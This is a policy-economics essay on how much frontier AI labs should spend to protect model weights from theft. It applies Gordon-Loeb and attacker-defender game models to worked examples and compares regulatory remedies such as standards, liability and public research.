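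The ranking covers all of AI security, so it doesn't directly compare controls that protect against weight theft. Three authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs. Irregular could benefit from some of the recommendations, but it doesn't sell national deterrence strategies.

### How AI changes the returns

AI makes attacks cheaper, which lets people with few resources run operations that once required a team. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In these campaigns, a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each attacked many victims, on a scale that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

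In one criminal case, the attackers collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI systems increasingly automate tasks that once took advanced expertise, such as combining several exploits into one attack. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have warned that AI is increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Meserole expects attackers to go after poorly defended targets that were not previously worth the effort.

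RAND assumes that an OC3 operation has ten experienced professionals. If AI agents can do the work of nine of them, one person can run such an operation, and a lab should expect more of them. The hypothetical lab expected to lose $400 million a year to OC3 attacks, so halving their success rate would save $200 million. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the same improvement would save $600 million, so more frequent attacks can raise the return on ordinary controls.

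AI probably helps weaker attackers less with the methods that only states can manage. Most of those methods depend on people at the site, influence over suppliers or years of preparation, which a language model can't provide. Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because the company chose its most notable cases and none of those it describes involved stolen model weights.

State attackers also benefit from automation. Anthropic found a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected. People intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Attackers used to have to put effort into getting new tools each time defenders recognised the old ones, and automation removes much of that effort.

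Meserole describes AI agents that help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, deciding which are most urgent, and writing and testing fixes. In 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have programmes that give trusted defenders access to such abilities. A lab also has the advantage that it can use its newest model before outsiders can and search its own private code.

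Fixing a flaw protects a lab against every tier of attacker, because even a state that had collected the flaw can no longer use it. But fixes may do little to stop a state until nearly all the flaws it holds are gone. If an agency holds 50 zero-days that work against a lab and AI helps the lab fix 80% of them, the agency still has ten, which may be enough to get through several layers of defense. It would have one left if the lab fixed 98%.

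At SL3, RAND allows two days to install critical updates on personal devices and seven days on production systems. Anthropic describes criminals who race to attack systems that have not yet installed a published fix, so even these deadlines may be too long. Using AI to test and install updates faster is probably one of the better investments for a lab, though it doesn't protect against a bribed employee or a tampered chip.

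### What partial success is worth

A lab can gain a lot from defences that a state could still beat, partly because they delay the theft. If a stolen model loses half its value every six months as newer models replace it, a theft that takes a year gives the thief only a quarter of the original value. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* treats this kind of delay as a way to move from SL3 towards SL4.

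Delay also makes detection more likely. If monitoring has a 5% chance each day of noticing a theft in progress, it will catch a one-day theft 5% of the time and a 50-day theft 92% of the time. An egress limit and a monitoring team are therefore worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

The Russian case suggests that monitoring for large outbound transfers will lose less of its value than software that recognises known malware. A thief can rewrite malware as often as necessary, but still has to move a very large file out of the building. Bait files are more doubtful. RAND includes them at SL3 but reports that many experts consider them ineffective.

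Better controls also help by forcing a state to use its best people and tools, because even a leading state can run far fewer OC5 operations than OC4 ones. With two OC4 attempts a year and a 20% success rate, the hypothetical lab has an 89% chance of losing its weights within five years. Suppose better controls cut the OC4 success rate to 2%, and the state responds by also running one OC5 operation during those five years, with a 50% chance of success. The risk falls to 59%, so the controls prevent theft in about 30 of every 100 such cases.

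Delaying a theft is less useful when the harm it causes doesn't fade with time. When a model is stolen, the company mainly loses its commercial lead, which would shrink anyway as competitors catch up. But a model that can help people build biological weapons may be just as dangerous a year after the theft, so a defence that only delays attackers can protect a lab's income much better than it protects the public.

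## Economic models of how much to spend on security

Partial protection is worth paying for, but only up to a point. Gordon and Loeb (2002) give the best-known way of finding that point in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*: a company should keep spending until the next dollar on security lowers its expected loss by exactly one dollar. The paper has been cited more than 2,100 times, with more citations in 2025 than in any earlier year, according to the cybersecurity website ActiveCyber (2026).

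### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model has four quantities:

- v, the vulnerability: the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security
- L, the potential loss: the damage from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks at all
- z, the extra money the company spends on security
- S(z, v), the breach probability: the probability that an attack succeeds after the company has spent z

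With no extra spending, the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers it to S(z, v) × L, so the company's net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before, and that no amount of money brings it all the way to zero. The net benefit is then greatest where its slope is zero, which gives the condition

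−(∂S/∂z) × L = 1

The left side is the marginal return on security spending. If even the first dollar saves less than a dollar, the company should spend nothing.

Getting a budget out of this condition requires a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb work with two families of curves. The first is

S = v / (az + 1)^β

where a and β (which is at least 1) measure how much protection a dollar buys. The second is

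S = v^(az + 1)

Gordon and Loeb chose both curves for their simplicity and did not fit either to data. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, objects that there is no reason to think any real system follows either one.

### A worked case

A hypothetical lab would lose $10 billion if someone stole its weights. A thief is certain to try this year and has a 30% chance of success against the lab's present controls, so the expected loss is $3 billion. Spending reduces the risk according to the first family, with β = 1 and a = 1 per $100 million, so the first $100 million halves the risk.

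| Extra spending | Probability of theft | Expected loss avoided by the last $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 30% | – |
| $100 million | 15% | $1,500 million |
| $200 million | 10% | $500 million |
| $300 million | 7.5% | $250 million |
| $400 million | 6% | $150 million |
| $500 million | 5% | $100 million |
| $600 million | 4.3% | $71 million |

The best stopping point lies between $400 million and $500 million. For this curve the condition becomes avL / (az + 1)² = 1, so

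z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

Here avL is 30 and its square root is 5.48, so the lab should spend about $448 million. That leaves a 5.5% chance of theft and an expected loss of $548 million. Each additional dollar spent on security would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. Spending and expected loss together come to just under $1 billion, compared with an expected loss of $3 billion if the lab spent nothing.

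The second family gives a different budget. With the same numbers, each $100 million multiplies the probability of theft by 0.3, so it falls from 30% to 9%, then to 2.7% and 0.8%. The optimum is now

z = ln(avL × ln(1/v)) / (a × ln(1/v))

or about $298 million, which leaves a risk of 0.8%. The lab would spend a third less and end up with less than a sixth of the risk. Both curves satisfy Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, so a lab can't choose between them without knowing how its own controls perform.

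### The 37% ceiling

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The ceiling for the invented lab is therefore about $1.1 billion, which is 37% of its $3 billion expected loss, not of the full $10 billion. The lab's two optimal budgets are well below that, at 15% and 10% of the expected loss.

With β = 1 in the first family, the ceiling is only 25%, or $750 million for this lab, whatever the value of a. Such a ceiling is useful because a is so hard to measure. A lab that doesn't know how much risk its next dollar would remove can still set an upper limit on its budget, provided the curve has roughly the right shape.

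Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the proof to every breach function that is log-convex in spending. On a log-convex curve, each dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. The proof is short. Call the best budget z* and the expected loss that remains after spending it r. At that point the next dollar saves one dollar, so it removes a fraction 1/r of the remaining loss. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a fraction, so together they must have divided the original expected loss by at least e^(z*/r):

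vL ≥ r × e^(z*/r)

Writing u for z*/r and rearranging gives

z* / vL ≤ u × e^(−u)

The right side is at most 1/e, which it reaches when u = 1, meaning that the lab's spending equals its remaining expected loss.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect this shape. If controls work independently, each one multiplies the probability of a successful attack by some factor. A company that buys the most cost-effective controls first will then move along a curve that is approximately log-convex. RAND's independent layers of security would behave this way. A flaw that every layer shares does not by itself invalidate the rule, because Gordon and Loeb found that their ceiling still holds, at least for the first family, when spending cannot remove some of the risk.

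### Attackers who almost always succeed

The two families disagree most about the strongest attackers. If the thief is a top intelligence agency with a 99% chance of success, the same $10 billion loss gives these results:

| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Best budget at v = 30% | $448 million | $298 million |
| Remaining probability of theft | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Best budget at v = 99% | $895 million | Nothing |
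| Remaining probability of theft | 10% | 99% |

In the second family, $100 million now multiplies the risk by 0.99, taking it from 99% to about 98%. That reduces the expected loss by $99 million, so the lab would lose $1 million by spending the money. Gordon and Loeb conclude that a company may do best to concentrate on information of medium vulnerability, since the least vulnerable is already safe and the most vulnerable costs too much to protect. Their example of highly vulnerable information is a company's plan to sell a business unit, which too many employees and business contacts could leak. Research ideas at an AI lab resemble that plan more than model weights do.

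The advice to spend nothing is very sensitive to the estimated loss, though. If a theft cost $11 billion instead of $10 billion, the best budget in the second family would jump from zero to about $900 million. That would cut the risk only from 99% to 90% and leave the lab only $42 million better off. At $20 billion, the best budget would be $6.8 billion, which would cut the risk to 50%. No lab can estimate its loss precisely enough to tell which case applies.

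Neither curve describes a state attacker well. The first overstates the effect of spending, because it implies that $100 million would halve an agency's chance of success however many ways in it has. The second understates the effect, because it leaves out the steep part of the S-curve. An attacker's high chance of success is therefore a poor reason to give up on defense. Gordon and Loeb stress that the decision depends on how far the spending would lower the expected loss.

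### How well the assumptions fit an AI lab

Gordon and Loeb treat the loss as a fixed amount that the company can estimate, such as the profits it would lose. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, counts algorithms and intellectual property among the information the model can cover, so it can reasonably be applied to AI model weights. But the value of weights is unusually hard to estimate and can change quickly.

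*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which developers stop increasing the computing power used for training and instead spend 100 times more on running each model. A thief would then save only the cost of training a model of the old size, and would still have to pay the large bill for running it. That training cost has been falling about fourfold a year. If the invented lab's own loss fell at the same rate, its best budget in the first family would drop from $448 million to $174 million after one year and $37 million after two. But the loss need not follow the cost of training, because a lab whose lead over its competitors is growing may have more to lose every year, even if an equally good model becomes cheaper to build.

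The vulnerability, v, is no easier to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Labs therefore have no confirmed public cases from which to estimate v, and the lack of cases does not show that v is low.

Gordon and Loeb assume that the owner is risk-neutral, meaning that the owner cares only about average outcomes and would be equally happy with a certain gain of $50,000 and a coin toss between gaining $200,000 and losing $100,000. This is reasonable for a large company facing a small loss. It is less convincing for a lab whose weights make up much of its value, and the paper explicitly excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. An owner who fears large losses should spend more. If the invented lab's owner treated the $10 billion loss as though it were $20 billion,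 the best budget in the first family would rise to $675 million. L includes harm to people outside the company only if the company has to pay for it.

The model also covers only a single threat, whose frequency the company cannot change. Gordon and Loeb mention an exception that matters to labs, where every employee with access is a possible thief and cutting the number of people with access makes the threat less frequent. A lab faces several tiers of attacker, each with its own curve. It can apply the model to each tier separately, as long as it adds up what a control saves across all of them.

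The Gordon-Loeb model covers a single period and assumes that a second breach adds nothing to the loss. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) instead models attacks that arrive over time, at random and in clusters. Assuming that a second breach adds nothing is reasonable for the weights of a single AI model if the first thief publishes them. It is less reasonable for a lab that keeps releasing new models, because each one gives the lab something else to lose, and an attacker who got in last year may still be inside.

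### When half a defence is worth little

The 37% ceiling depends on smooth, diminishing returns, which the defences a lab needs against states probably don't have. According to Willemson, Kjell Hausken gave the first counterexamples by trying other return curves. On one of them, returns increase and then diminish, as on the S-curve that probably describes state attackers. The best budget on Hausken's curve is zero while vulnerability is low, then jumps to a substantial sum as vulnerability rises. If returns are constant or keep increasing, the best budget is either nothing or the maximum.

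The 37% ceiling fails in the earlier example of the thief with five routes. Closing each route costs $10 million, and the chance of theft stays at 40% until all five are closed. If a theft would cost $150 million, the expected loss is $60 million, so the lab should spend $50 million, or 83% of the expected loss, to close every route. A manager who stopped at the ceiling would spend $22 million and close two routes, leaving the chance of theft at 40%.

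Willemson went further and broke the rule without leaving Gordon and Loeb's framework. His curve falls to zero once spending reaches some amount b:

S = v × (1 − z/b)^k

When k is slightly above 2, the best budget can come close to 50% of the expected loss. This result still holds after a small change to the curve that makes it satisfy all of the original conditions. Without the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, k can approach 1 and the best budget can approach 100% of the expected loss. With k close to 1, the curve is almost a straight line, so each dollar removes nearly as much risk as the one before, and if the first dollar is worth spending, nearly all the others are too.

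Large fixed costs have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb's result assumes that the company already has some security in place, so even a little more money helps. Suppose the invented lab first had to spend $1.5 billion on an isolated building before any of the gains in the first family began. Its total budget would be $1.95 billion, or 65% of its expected loss, and it would still come out about $500 million ahead. If the building cost more than about $2 billion, the lab should not build it. For SL5, where Nevo's estimate runs to tens of billions of dollars, fixed costs could easily determine the right budget, and the 37% figure would be little help.

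### When the attacker responds

A real thief can react to better security by trying harder, trying again or giving up. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, model this as a game in two moves, adapting a Cold War model of weapons deployment that dates back to RAND around 1951. The defender spends money to lower s, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker sees the result and chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt costs the attacker c and a successful theft is worth G, the attacker maximises

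G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y

where y is the number of attempts. The expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. Attacking stops being worthwhile once

s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

which is roughly c/G when attempts are cheap compared with the prize. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of pushing s down to this level the price of deterrence.

The game drastically changes the invented lab's budget. If a state values the weights at $1 billion and each attempt costs it $2 million, it will give up only when an attempt has less than a 0.2% chance of success. The table shows what would happen if the lab spent the amount that is best against a fixed attacker and each attempt had a 30% chance of success.

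| Curve | Budget against a fixed attacker | Attempts by the state | Chance that at least one succeeds | Price of deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First family | $448 million | 59 | 96% | $14.9 billion |
| Second family | $298 million | 171 | 76% | $416 million |

In the first family, deterrence costs more than the weights are worth to the lab, and a smaller budget only makes the state try more often, so the lab's best choice against this attacker is to spend nothing. In the second family, adding $118 million to the original $298 million would persuade the state to stop, which removes an expected loss of $7.6 billion. As with the five routes, most of the benefit comes from the last part of the budget.

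Ebel and Mitra find that a defender's best choice is always one of three, which they label "all in", "some" and "none". All in means paying the full price of deterrence. A small change in the initial vulnerability can change which choice is best. Over broad ranges of vulnerability, the best budget is larger than in the Gordon-Loeb model, and it can approach the entire potential loss.

In their model, the attacker's effort first rises as the defender spends more, because a harder target takes more attempts. It falls only when the defender spends more still. A rise in attacks after a lab improves its security therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lab wasted its money.

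The game exaggerates the threat in some ways. It puts no limit on the attacker's capacity, and 171 operations against one lab is implausible when RAND estimates that a leading state runs somewhat more than 100 operations of this kind a year against all its targets. Each failed attempt may also expose a tool or alert the lab, so later attempts should become more expensive. And the attacker in the game knows s and cares only about average gains, whereas a government may want a model for reasons that can't be given a monetary value. Even so, the game's main lesson holds, which is that a budget that looks sensible against one attempt can be far too small against an attacker who can afford to keep trying.

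Gordon (2025) has since acknowledged the importance of such games. He writes in *Risk Matters* that AI has made the contest between attackers and defenders faster and more complex, and that no defensive strategy is best whatever the attacker does. He still recommends the original model as the framework for setting a budget.

### Weakest links

A company can also spend money on security and still be poorly protected because it spends in the wrong place. The economist Hal Varian distinguished three cases in which several parties' security depends on the sum of their efforts, on the best single effort, or on the worst. The third case, called the weakest link, describes a lab whose weights pass through several teams, cloud providers and suppliers. If one of them is careless, the others gain little by being more careful.

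The same dollar can therefore be worth a lot at one supplier and nothing at another. The money is best spent raising the weakest party's security to the level of the next weakest, then raising both together. Removing the weakest party's access may cost even less. The Gordon-Loeb curve is based on the assumption that managers already spend each dollar where it helps most, which a lab can do only if it knows where its weakest link is.

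A defender often doesn't know which attacks are coming. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models this uncertainty over many periods. The defender protects one asset against several possible threats and can block each with a separate defence. It can pay for defences in advance, or wait to see where attackers get in and block that route afterwards. The better choice depends on how much the defender knows about the coming attacks and how expensive it is to upgrade later. Waiting can be rational even when good defences are for sale, which may explain why many companies seem to spend too little on security.

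An example shows when waiting makes sense. A company has ten possible weak points, each costing $20 million to fix, and attackers will exploit two of them. Fixing all ten in advance costs $200 million. Waiting for the attacks and then fixing only those two costs $40 million plus the losses from two attacks, so waiting is cheaper if each attack costs less than $80 million. If the company knew in advance which two the attackers would choose, it could avoid the losses and $160 million of spending. That puts an upper limit on what intelligence about attackers is worth to the company.

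Böhme and Moore's two case studies are payment card security and the hijacking of ordinary computers for online crime. In both, attacks are frequent and defenders can usually absorb a single loss, so they can learn from each attack. Theft of model weights doesn't fit this pattern, because the first success could cost billions of dollars and the lab may never find out which route the thief used. Reacting after an attack is reasonable for stolen API keys or hijacked computing time, but a lab has to pay for most of its defences against weight theft beforehand.

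### The model in practice

*Cybersecurity Budgeting*, a 2026 paper by Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou, applies the model to a period in which AI has made attacks more frequent and more damaging. According to the Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), the paper discusses eight obstacles to setting a security budget. Several are familiar at AI labs: nobody sees the attacks that a control prevented, breach probabilities are extremely uncertain, catastrophic losses are hard to price, and nobody knows exactly how much protection a dollar buys. Another obstacle is that the finance chief often controls the budget while the security chief is accountable for the results.

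The three researchers keep 37% of the expected loss as a general cap on security spending. In response to the criticism that the model is static, they tell companies to update their estimates of the probability of attack, the potential loss and the effectiveness of their controls as new information arrives. They also suggest judging security by measures of risk rather than by whether a department kept to its budget, and note that some firms now tie executives' pay to security.

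Updating is good advice for phishing or unpatched software, where a lab gets new evidence every week. For weight theft, a lab may get no new evidence for years and could easily mistake a quiet year for proof of good security. Hausken's and Willemson's curves show why the general cap is also doubtful against states. An earlier guide to using the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), acknowledges that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions do not hold.

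That guide is the more practical of the two for a manager because it replaces the calculus with four steps. The company estimates the value of each set of information, estimates the probability that it will be breached, and multiplies the two in a grid. It then increases spending on protecting each set in equal increments, stopping when the next increment would save less than it costs.

The guide's example is an invented maker of household appliances with 20 sets of information, each worth between $20 million and $100 million, which it protects by spending in portions of $1 million. A set worth $100 million with a 20% chance of a breach gets $4 million of protection, while an equally valuable set with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. The guide assumes that cheap fixes work best on the most vulnerable information, so $3 million is enough to remove nearly all of that set's risk. In the second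 Gordon-Loeb family, very vulnerable information also gets little money, but because spending does too little to reduce its risk, so a manager can't tell from the budgets alone which reason applies.

Nobody appears to have published an economic model of how much to spend on protecting AI weights. Murray and colleagues' risk estimates use a similar method, but they concern attackers who use AI, not thieves who steal it. A lab therefore has to make its own estimates of the loss, the probabilities and the curve. Depending on those estimates, the recommended spending for the invented lab in the examples above ranges from nothing to several billion dollars.

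### Comparing options without trusting the total

A lab can still use these models to compare options. Suppose two packages of controls cost $50 million each, and one would lower the yearly probability of theft from 30% to 25% while the other would lower it to 22%. The second is better whether the weights are worth $1 billion or $100 billion. The size of the loss matters only for deciding whether to buy at all. The first package is worth buying if a theft would cost more than $1 billion, and the second if it would cost more than $625 million. A lab that is sure a theft would cost it more than $1 billion doesn't need a better estimate.

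This works only if the two packages stop equally costly thefts. If one mainly stops gangs and the other mainly stops states, the lab has to estimate the cost of a theft by each before it can rank the packages.

A lab can also use the model to work out how large a loss would justify its budget. In the first family, if the risk of theft is 30% and the first $100 million of spending halves it, a lab that stops at $100 million is acting as if a theft would cost it about $1.3 billion. A lab that spends $1 billion is acting as if a theft would cost it $40 billion. If the first lab's board believes its weights are worth $10 billion, then either the lab's present risk is much lower than 30%, more spending would reduce the risk less than the curve implies, or the lab is spending too little. The board can ask the security team which of these is true and what evidence the team has.

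## Why a lab may spend less than society needs

A lab that sets its security budget with the Gordon-Loeb model counts only its own losses, so it arrives at the private optimum. At the social optimum, one more dollar spent on security would lower the combined expected losses of the lab and everyone else by exactly one dollar. The two optima differ when a theft would also cause losses outside the lab, which economists call externalities. If a foreign agency used a stolen model to attack hospitals, for example, the hospitals and their patients would bear most of the loss.

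### The size of the gap

On the first family of curves, the invented lab with $10 billion to lose should spend about $448 million. Suppose the same theft would cost society $100 billion in total, including the lab's $10 billion. The same formula then gives the social optimum:

z = (√300 − 1) × $100 million, or about $1.63 billion

| | Private optimum | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $448 million | $1,632 million |
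| Probability of theft | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| Lab's expected loss | $548 million | $173 million |
| Everyone else's expected loss | $4.9 billion | $1.6 billion |

The extra $1.18 billion of spending would save outsiders about $3.4 billion and the lab $375 million. Society would be $2.6 billion better off, but the lab would be $810 million worse off. A lab that answers only to its shareholders would therefore stop at $448 million.

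The loss is ten times larger, but the best budget is only 3.6 times larger because returns diminish. On the second family of curves, the budget rises only from $298 million to $489 million. The gap therefore depends both on how much protection the next dollar buys and on the harm to the public, which is very uncertain. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), points out that AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, has little history to show how a company's poor security could cause serious public harm. A regulator may have good reason to think labs spend too little, but cannot calculate the right amount precisely.

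### Externalities and competition

Nevo gives two reasons why labs spend too little. The first is that they bear only a fraction of the harm. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) warned that such externalities may lead even rational companies to underinvest in security.

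Nevo's second reason is competition, which can cause underspending even if a theft would harm nobody outside the labs. Suppose two equal labs are considering strict controls that would cost each lab $200 million, reduce its expected loss by $400 million and delay its next model by a month. A lab that adopts them alone loses $500 million in profit to its rival, but if both adopt them, neither loses customers. The table shows how much one lab gains or loses compared with what happens if neither adopts them.

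| | Rival does not adopt | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Lab does not adopt | $0 | +$500 million |
| Lab adopts | −$300 million | +$200 million |

Each lab earns more by not adopting the controls, whatever its rival does. Both therefore gain nothing, although both could have gained $200 million by adopting them. The lost $500 million matters greatly to the lab, but it costs society nothing because the rival gains the same amount.

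Some labs' safety policies allow for this pressure. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI expects competitive pressure to increase as AI speeds up AI development.

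Competition can also push spending too high. A thief who would accept any leading model may move on to a less secure lab, so some of the first lab's spending only shifts the theft to a competitor. This probably matters more with criminals than with a leading state, which has enough teams to attack several labs.

### Incentives that narrow the gap

Labs already have reasons to protect their valuable trade secrets, and many have the money and expertise to do so. If the invented lab bore $50 billion of the $100 billion loss, its best budget would be about $1.1 billion, more than two thirds of the social optimum. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese companies could turn a stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and undercut the original developer. A lab has a strong interest in preventing that, but it has less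 to lose from an intelligence agency that uses the model only for spying.

A security failure can damage a lab's reputation or drive away investors only if people learn about it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst lists ways an AI failure could hurt shareholders, including lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower product launches and lost trust among business customers. The analyst was discussing malfunctioning AI agents, which people usually notice. A state that steals model weights has strong reason to keep the theft secret, so the lab may never face those losses.

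Government contracts reward good security if agencies insist on it, but the reward may be too small. The invented lab would need at least $810 million a year in extra profit to make spending the socially optimal amount on security worthwhile. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on adopting commercial AI quickly at nearly $200 million. Even if one lab had received all of that as profit, it would have covered only about a quarter of the extra profit needed, though larger contracts could be enough.

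Liability is also weak when nobody can trace an attack to a stolen model. According to the same framework, legal protections written for traditional military equipment can shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated.

Labs do sometimes act to prevent harm to the public. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard because of a possible weapons risk, not a threat to its profits. But such a voluntary commitment is hardest to keep when it costs the most, and it is hard for outsiders to check.

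### Why good security is hard to prove

*Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models companies that protect both themselves and their clients. Clients cannot see how much a company spends on security, so careful companies may try to signal their spending, but companies still spend too little. In the model, a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum level of spending or by making companies bear losses that would otherwise fall on their clients.

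An AI lab finds it even harder than most companies to show that it is secure. Publishing its defences in detail helps attackers plan. Even if the testers it hires fail to break in, a state agency might succeed. Weakness is much easier to demonstrate. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employee accounts.

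This secrecy makes it harder for rivals to restrain one another. The two labs in the example could agree that both will adopt the strict controls, but a lab that secretly broke the agreement would gain $500 million instead of $200 million. Its rival would see only that the cheating lab's next model had arrived on time. Each lab therefore has reason to suspect the other and to cheat first.

An outside inspector who publishes only a pass or fail could help, because the labs wouldn't have to reveal their defences to each other. Mitch and colleagues outline, among other schemes, an industry body that would certify labs after outside audits and list them in a public register. Its value would depend on the quality of the audits. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

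### Mandatory standards

A mandatory standard makes it more expensive to underspend on security. The invented lab would save $810 million by ignoring a rule that required the socially optimal level of spending, so it would comply only if the expected penalty were higher. The fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion if the lab had a 50% chance of being caught, and $8.1 billion if the chance were 10%, so better inspections can substitute for much larger fines. A standard also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of spending more on security, at least among labs in the same country.

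Mitch and colleagues describe a version for developers whose models exceed a threshold of training computation. Congress would create the scheme, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would run it. The scheme would include inspections, government break-in tests, whistleblower protection, graduated fines and the power to suspend operations.

Their study of other industries shows how much depends on enforcement:

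- **Nuclear power:** Nobody can run a US plant without a licence, which the regulator can suspend or revoke. The regulator also concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems.
- **Chemicals:** High-risk sites had to meet 18 security goals but could choose how. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023.
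- **Health care:** The rules cover more than a million organisations. The number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. When the government began auditing organisations that had assessed themselves, it found many without basic safeguards for health records.

Defence contractors once certified their own cybersecurity too. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor login, and the Pentagon now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment.

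A regulator could inspect the few frontier labs far more closely than the health department can inspect a million organisations. But keeping the rules current would be harder than it is for chemical plants, because AI changes much faster. The study doesn't show which system produces the best security, because too little performance data is public.

Existing US rules mostly take a lighter approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A House bill would add independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could make a lab's promises more credible, but they don't by themselves set a minimum level of protection.

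### Liability and procurement

Liability makes a lab count other people's losses as its own. If the invented lab expected to pay a tenth of the $90 billion that would fall on outsiders, its best budget would rise from $448 million to $655 million. If it expected to pay half, the budget would be about $1.2 billion. But a lab can't pay more than it owns. With only $30 billion to lose in total, it would spend no more than about $850 million, even if courts held it responsible for all the losses.

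Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were seeking a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models in September 2026. The draft would also override state AI laws. A duty of care leaves labs free to choose their controls, but they may not learn what counts as careful until after a court case.

Procurement rules instead reward labs for security, because government agencies would buy only from labs that meet a standard. A lab that finds the standard too expensive could give up the agencies' business. Mitch and colleagues expect this to produce a medium level of security with a medium burden. Slow approvals can undermine the approach, as when delays in the existing federal programme for cloud services led some agencies to use uncertified providers.

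### Public research, buildings and help

Shared research changes how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose a public programme doubled the effect of the invented lab's spending, so that halving the risk took $50 million instead of $100 million. The lab's best budget would fall from $448 million to $337 million, and the probability of theft would fall from 5.5% to 3.9%. A lab can therefore spend less and be more secure, which is a reason not to judge labs by spending alone.

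IAPS's *After Mythos* calls for public research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware, and for a small pilot in running models securely, which would test whether stronger measures are feasible and what they cost. Nevo also wants the government to license some of the anti-tamper technology it has not shared. Developing such tools in advance doesn't slow a lab down, so competition is much less of an obstacle.

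A government-built facility is worth its cost only if the calculation includes its benefits to society. A $30 billion SL5 facility used for ten years would cost $3 billion a year before interest and running costs. If a theft would cost society $100 billion, the facility would have to lower the yearly probability of theft by 3 percentage points to pay for itself. Counting only the lab's own $10 billion loss raises the required reduction to 30 points, which is impossible once ordinary controls have cut the risk to 5.5%. Sharing the facility among several labs would improve the return.

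The government can also provide help that labs can't buy. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems with zero-days, physical break-ins and insider logins. Intelligence agencies could warn labs of planned thefts, and faster security clearances would let more employees receive the warnings. CSET notes that AI companies have asked for closer cooperation on countering espionage.

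Congress has considered more modest steps. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a Senate bill that would direct the NSA to write security guidance for sensitive AI systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a House bill that would have federal auditors examine how model weights are protected and would renew a law that lets companies share threat information without liability or antitrust concerns.

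### Who should pay

| Remedy | Effect on the lab's calculation | Who pays first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Low spending brings penalties | Lab | Needs skilled inspectors and current rules |
| Liability | Lab bears more of the outside harm | Lab | Secret thefts and bankruptcy |
| Procurement conditions | Good security wins contracts | Lab, then government through prices | Labs can opt out |
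| Shared research | Each dollar buys more protection | Taxpayers | Uncertain results |
| Government-built facilities | Lab avoids a huge fixed cost | Taxpayers | Expensive and slow to build |
| Testing and intelligence | Lab gets help it cannot buy | Taxpayers | Depends on trust between labs and agencies |

With a subsidy alone, the invented lab would spend the socially optimal amount only if the government paid 90% of its security costs, because the lab bears a tenth of the total loss. The lab would then pay $163 million and taxpayers about $1.47 billion.

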